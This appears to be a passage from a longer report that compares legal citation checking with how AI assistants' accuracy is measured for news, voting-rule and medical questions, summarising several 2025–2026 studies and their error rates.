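A retraction notice covers much less than a citator because it applies only to papers that should no longer count as evidence at all. If five larger studies later contradict an honest but mistaken paper, the journal has no reason to retract it. Readers learn of the disagreement from systematic reviews, which appear irregularly and may disagree with each other. A tool that removed every retracted paper would still have kept the 2016 aspirin advice, because it was never retracted.

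Retractions can also come too late. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a researcher who cites an apparently sound paper that is later retracted because its references were fabricated. If the researcher relied on the paper without examining the evidence behind it, the mistake has already spread. Reviews are especially vulnerable because many later authors repeat their conclusions. A court order that cites an invented case can start a similar chain, but an appeals court can vacate the order and tell everyone affected, while a journal cannot correct all the papers that relied on one it retracts.

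### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of AI answers about news. The EBU and the BBC organized the test. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

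An accurate answer with no clear source could count as a significant problem, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. The 20% figure is closer to what Magesh and colleagues measured, though the journalists could decide whether an error was serious enough to count. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study also lists faults that the legal schemes don't cover, such as an overconfident tone and crediting a story to a site that only republished it.

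The EBU and BBC said the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, although the two sets of results were not directly comparable. No successor to the 2025 study seems to have appeared. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news. The models have changed so much since the test that its figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

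Broadcasters have a motive to find errors, because an assistant can attach their name to something they never reported. But they don't see the answers people receive, and readers may not see the original articles. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU's Luis Jiménez complained that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from the audience, along with the accountability these provide.

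European law now offers a limited substitute for a signature. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text meant to inform the public to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) stresses that newsrooms may still use AI. The rule covers published text, so it does little for someone who privately asks a chatbot about the news.

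### Voting rules

Questions about voting resemble the Ohio debtor's question more than questions about news do, because the right answer depends on the state and the date, and an official body publishes it. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) recommends state election websites because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. A wrong answer can also do immediate harm, since a voter who trusts last cycle's deadline may lose the chance to vote.

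Early on, testers for the AI Democracy Projects (2024) rated about half of the models' answers to election questions inaccurate. Results vary widely among later tests, which used newer systems that could search the web.

States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in September and October 2025. When it repeated the test in January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. This is real progress, but at least 79 of those responses made no factual claim that could be wrong, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions during the test and returned only lists of links. With no errors in the remaining written answers, of which there were at most 323, the highest plausible error rate is about 1% for questions of this kind in three states.

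ChatGPT also gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its written answers about governors' races, so a voter could read an accurate list and still not learn that a candidate was running. It mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

A tougher test followed in June. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. They chose ten states, partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and five containing a false or misleading claim, and asked them all in English and Spanish. They compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts made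 the final decisions. The researchers used developer interfaces for five of the six models, and warn that voters may see something different. A company may add a notice or a link to official information only in its own app, so testers should use the version that voters use.

Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete. About 16% were correct but had an omission that could cause trouble, such as a missing required step, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four models between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek gave outdated answers 20% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice put Election Day on November 4 instead of November 3. Neither the number nor the type of citations was clearly related to accuracy, so citations offered little help in telling good answers from bad.

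The models were much better at rejecting false claims. They refuted most of the misleading ones, and no model endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The legal tools of 2024 also did best on false premises, although Das and colleagues' experimental systems often accepted them.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) released the largest voting study, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, in the autumn. It covers more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording is closer to real use than questions written by a specialist. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or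 skipping a required step. Reporting both figures separates harmful errors from minor ones, as Taranukhin and Shwartz want legal graders to do.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors across all the questions. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

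The error rates from June (12%) and October (13.9%) are similar, although the studies used different products, questions and states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher rate from a test by the company Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. As with the legal tools, each figure applies to the products and questions tested, not to AI on elections in general.

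Both large voting studies found that Spanish speakers received worse service. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 55% of the Spanish answers accurate and complete, 16 percentage points below the English answers. In the autumn study, 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An average over all users would hide this gap. Legal tests that use only English questions from well-documented jurisdictions could similarly miss worse performance in other languages and jurisdictions.

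Researchers cannot examine the answers chatbots gave voters unless someone recorded them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, therefore recommends asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. In law, briefs stay in the court file, so researchers can still study what Schwartz filed in 2023.

Better sources may reduce the errors more cheaply than better models. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would draw its information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works from autumn 2026. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies election data, argues in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) that reliable answers depend on the information infrastructure behind the tools. As a supplier, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the high share of outdated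 answers supports it. A maintained table of deadlines shows which voting rules are current, which is part of what a citator does for cases.

### Where the comparison with law fails

In law, an authoritative text can make a statement true. The deadline in *Kontrick* was nonjurisdictional because the Supreme Court said so, and the lower courts had to follow that ruling. The voting deadline is likewise whatever the state has lawfully set. A checker with the right text, the right date and enough legal skill can settle such questions by reading.

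The Task Force changed its advice on aspirin for preventing heart attacks after large trials found that the benefit to older people was small and the risk of bleeding serious. Aspirin had the same effects on patients in 2016, when the official guideline gave different advice. A medical tool can therefore describe the best available source perfectly and still give harmful advice. Tests that compare answers with sources would not detect this fault, which can only be found through a trial or a careful record of what happened to patients.

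False citations also do different damage in science. A legal argument loses its support if the brief's only authority for a rule does not exist, but a physics paper with an invented reference in its introduction may still report a sound experiment. NeurIPS suggested that some authors had given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference, in which case the entry would be wrong even though the work exists. Checking references is an easy way to test how carefully a paper was prepared, but a poor way to test whether its findings are true, since a paper with flawless references can still report data that nobody can reproduce.

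The legal comparison can also make AI look worse than it is, because judges write rulings about its errors but not about its correct answers. For voters and patients, it is often more relevant to compare the tool with what they would have used instead. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in randomized trials in the United Kingdom, where some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, reports that both groups' knowledge increased by roughly the same amount. An assistant can therefore make mistakes and still leave people as well informed as the usual alternative would. However, the trials covered political issues, which a reader can learn a good deal about from a partly wrong answer, whereas an answer that gives a voter the wrong deadline doesn't help them even if the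 rest is correct.

Gemini's 97.4% on medical exam questions is far above the roughly 60% that American medical students need to pass. In legal research, the AI products in the Vals study also scored higher than the lawyers. But exam questions state the relevant facts and have a known answer, whereas a doctor first has to find out which facts matter. A fair clinical test would compare patient outcomes for doctors with and without the AI tool. The studies of OpenEvidence described above compared it with other software or checked its references, so they don't show whether patients do better when their doctors use it.
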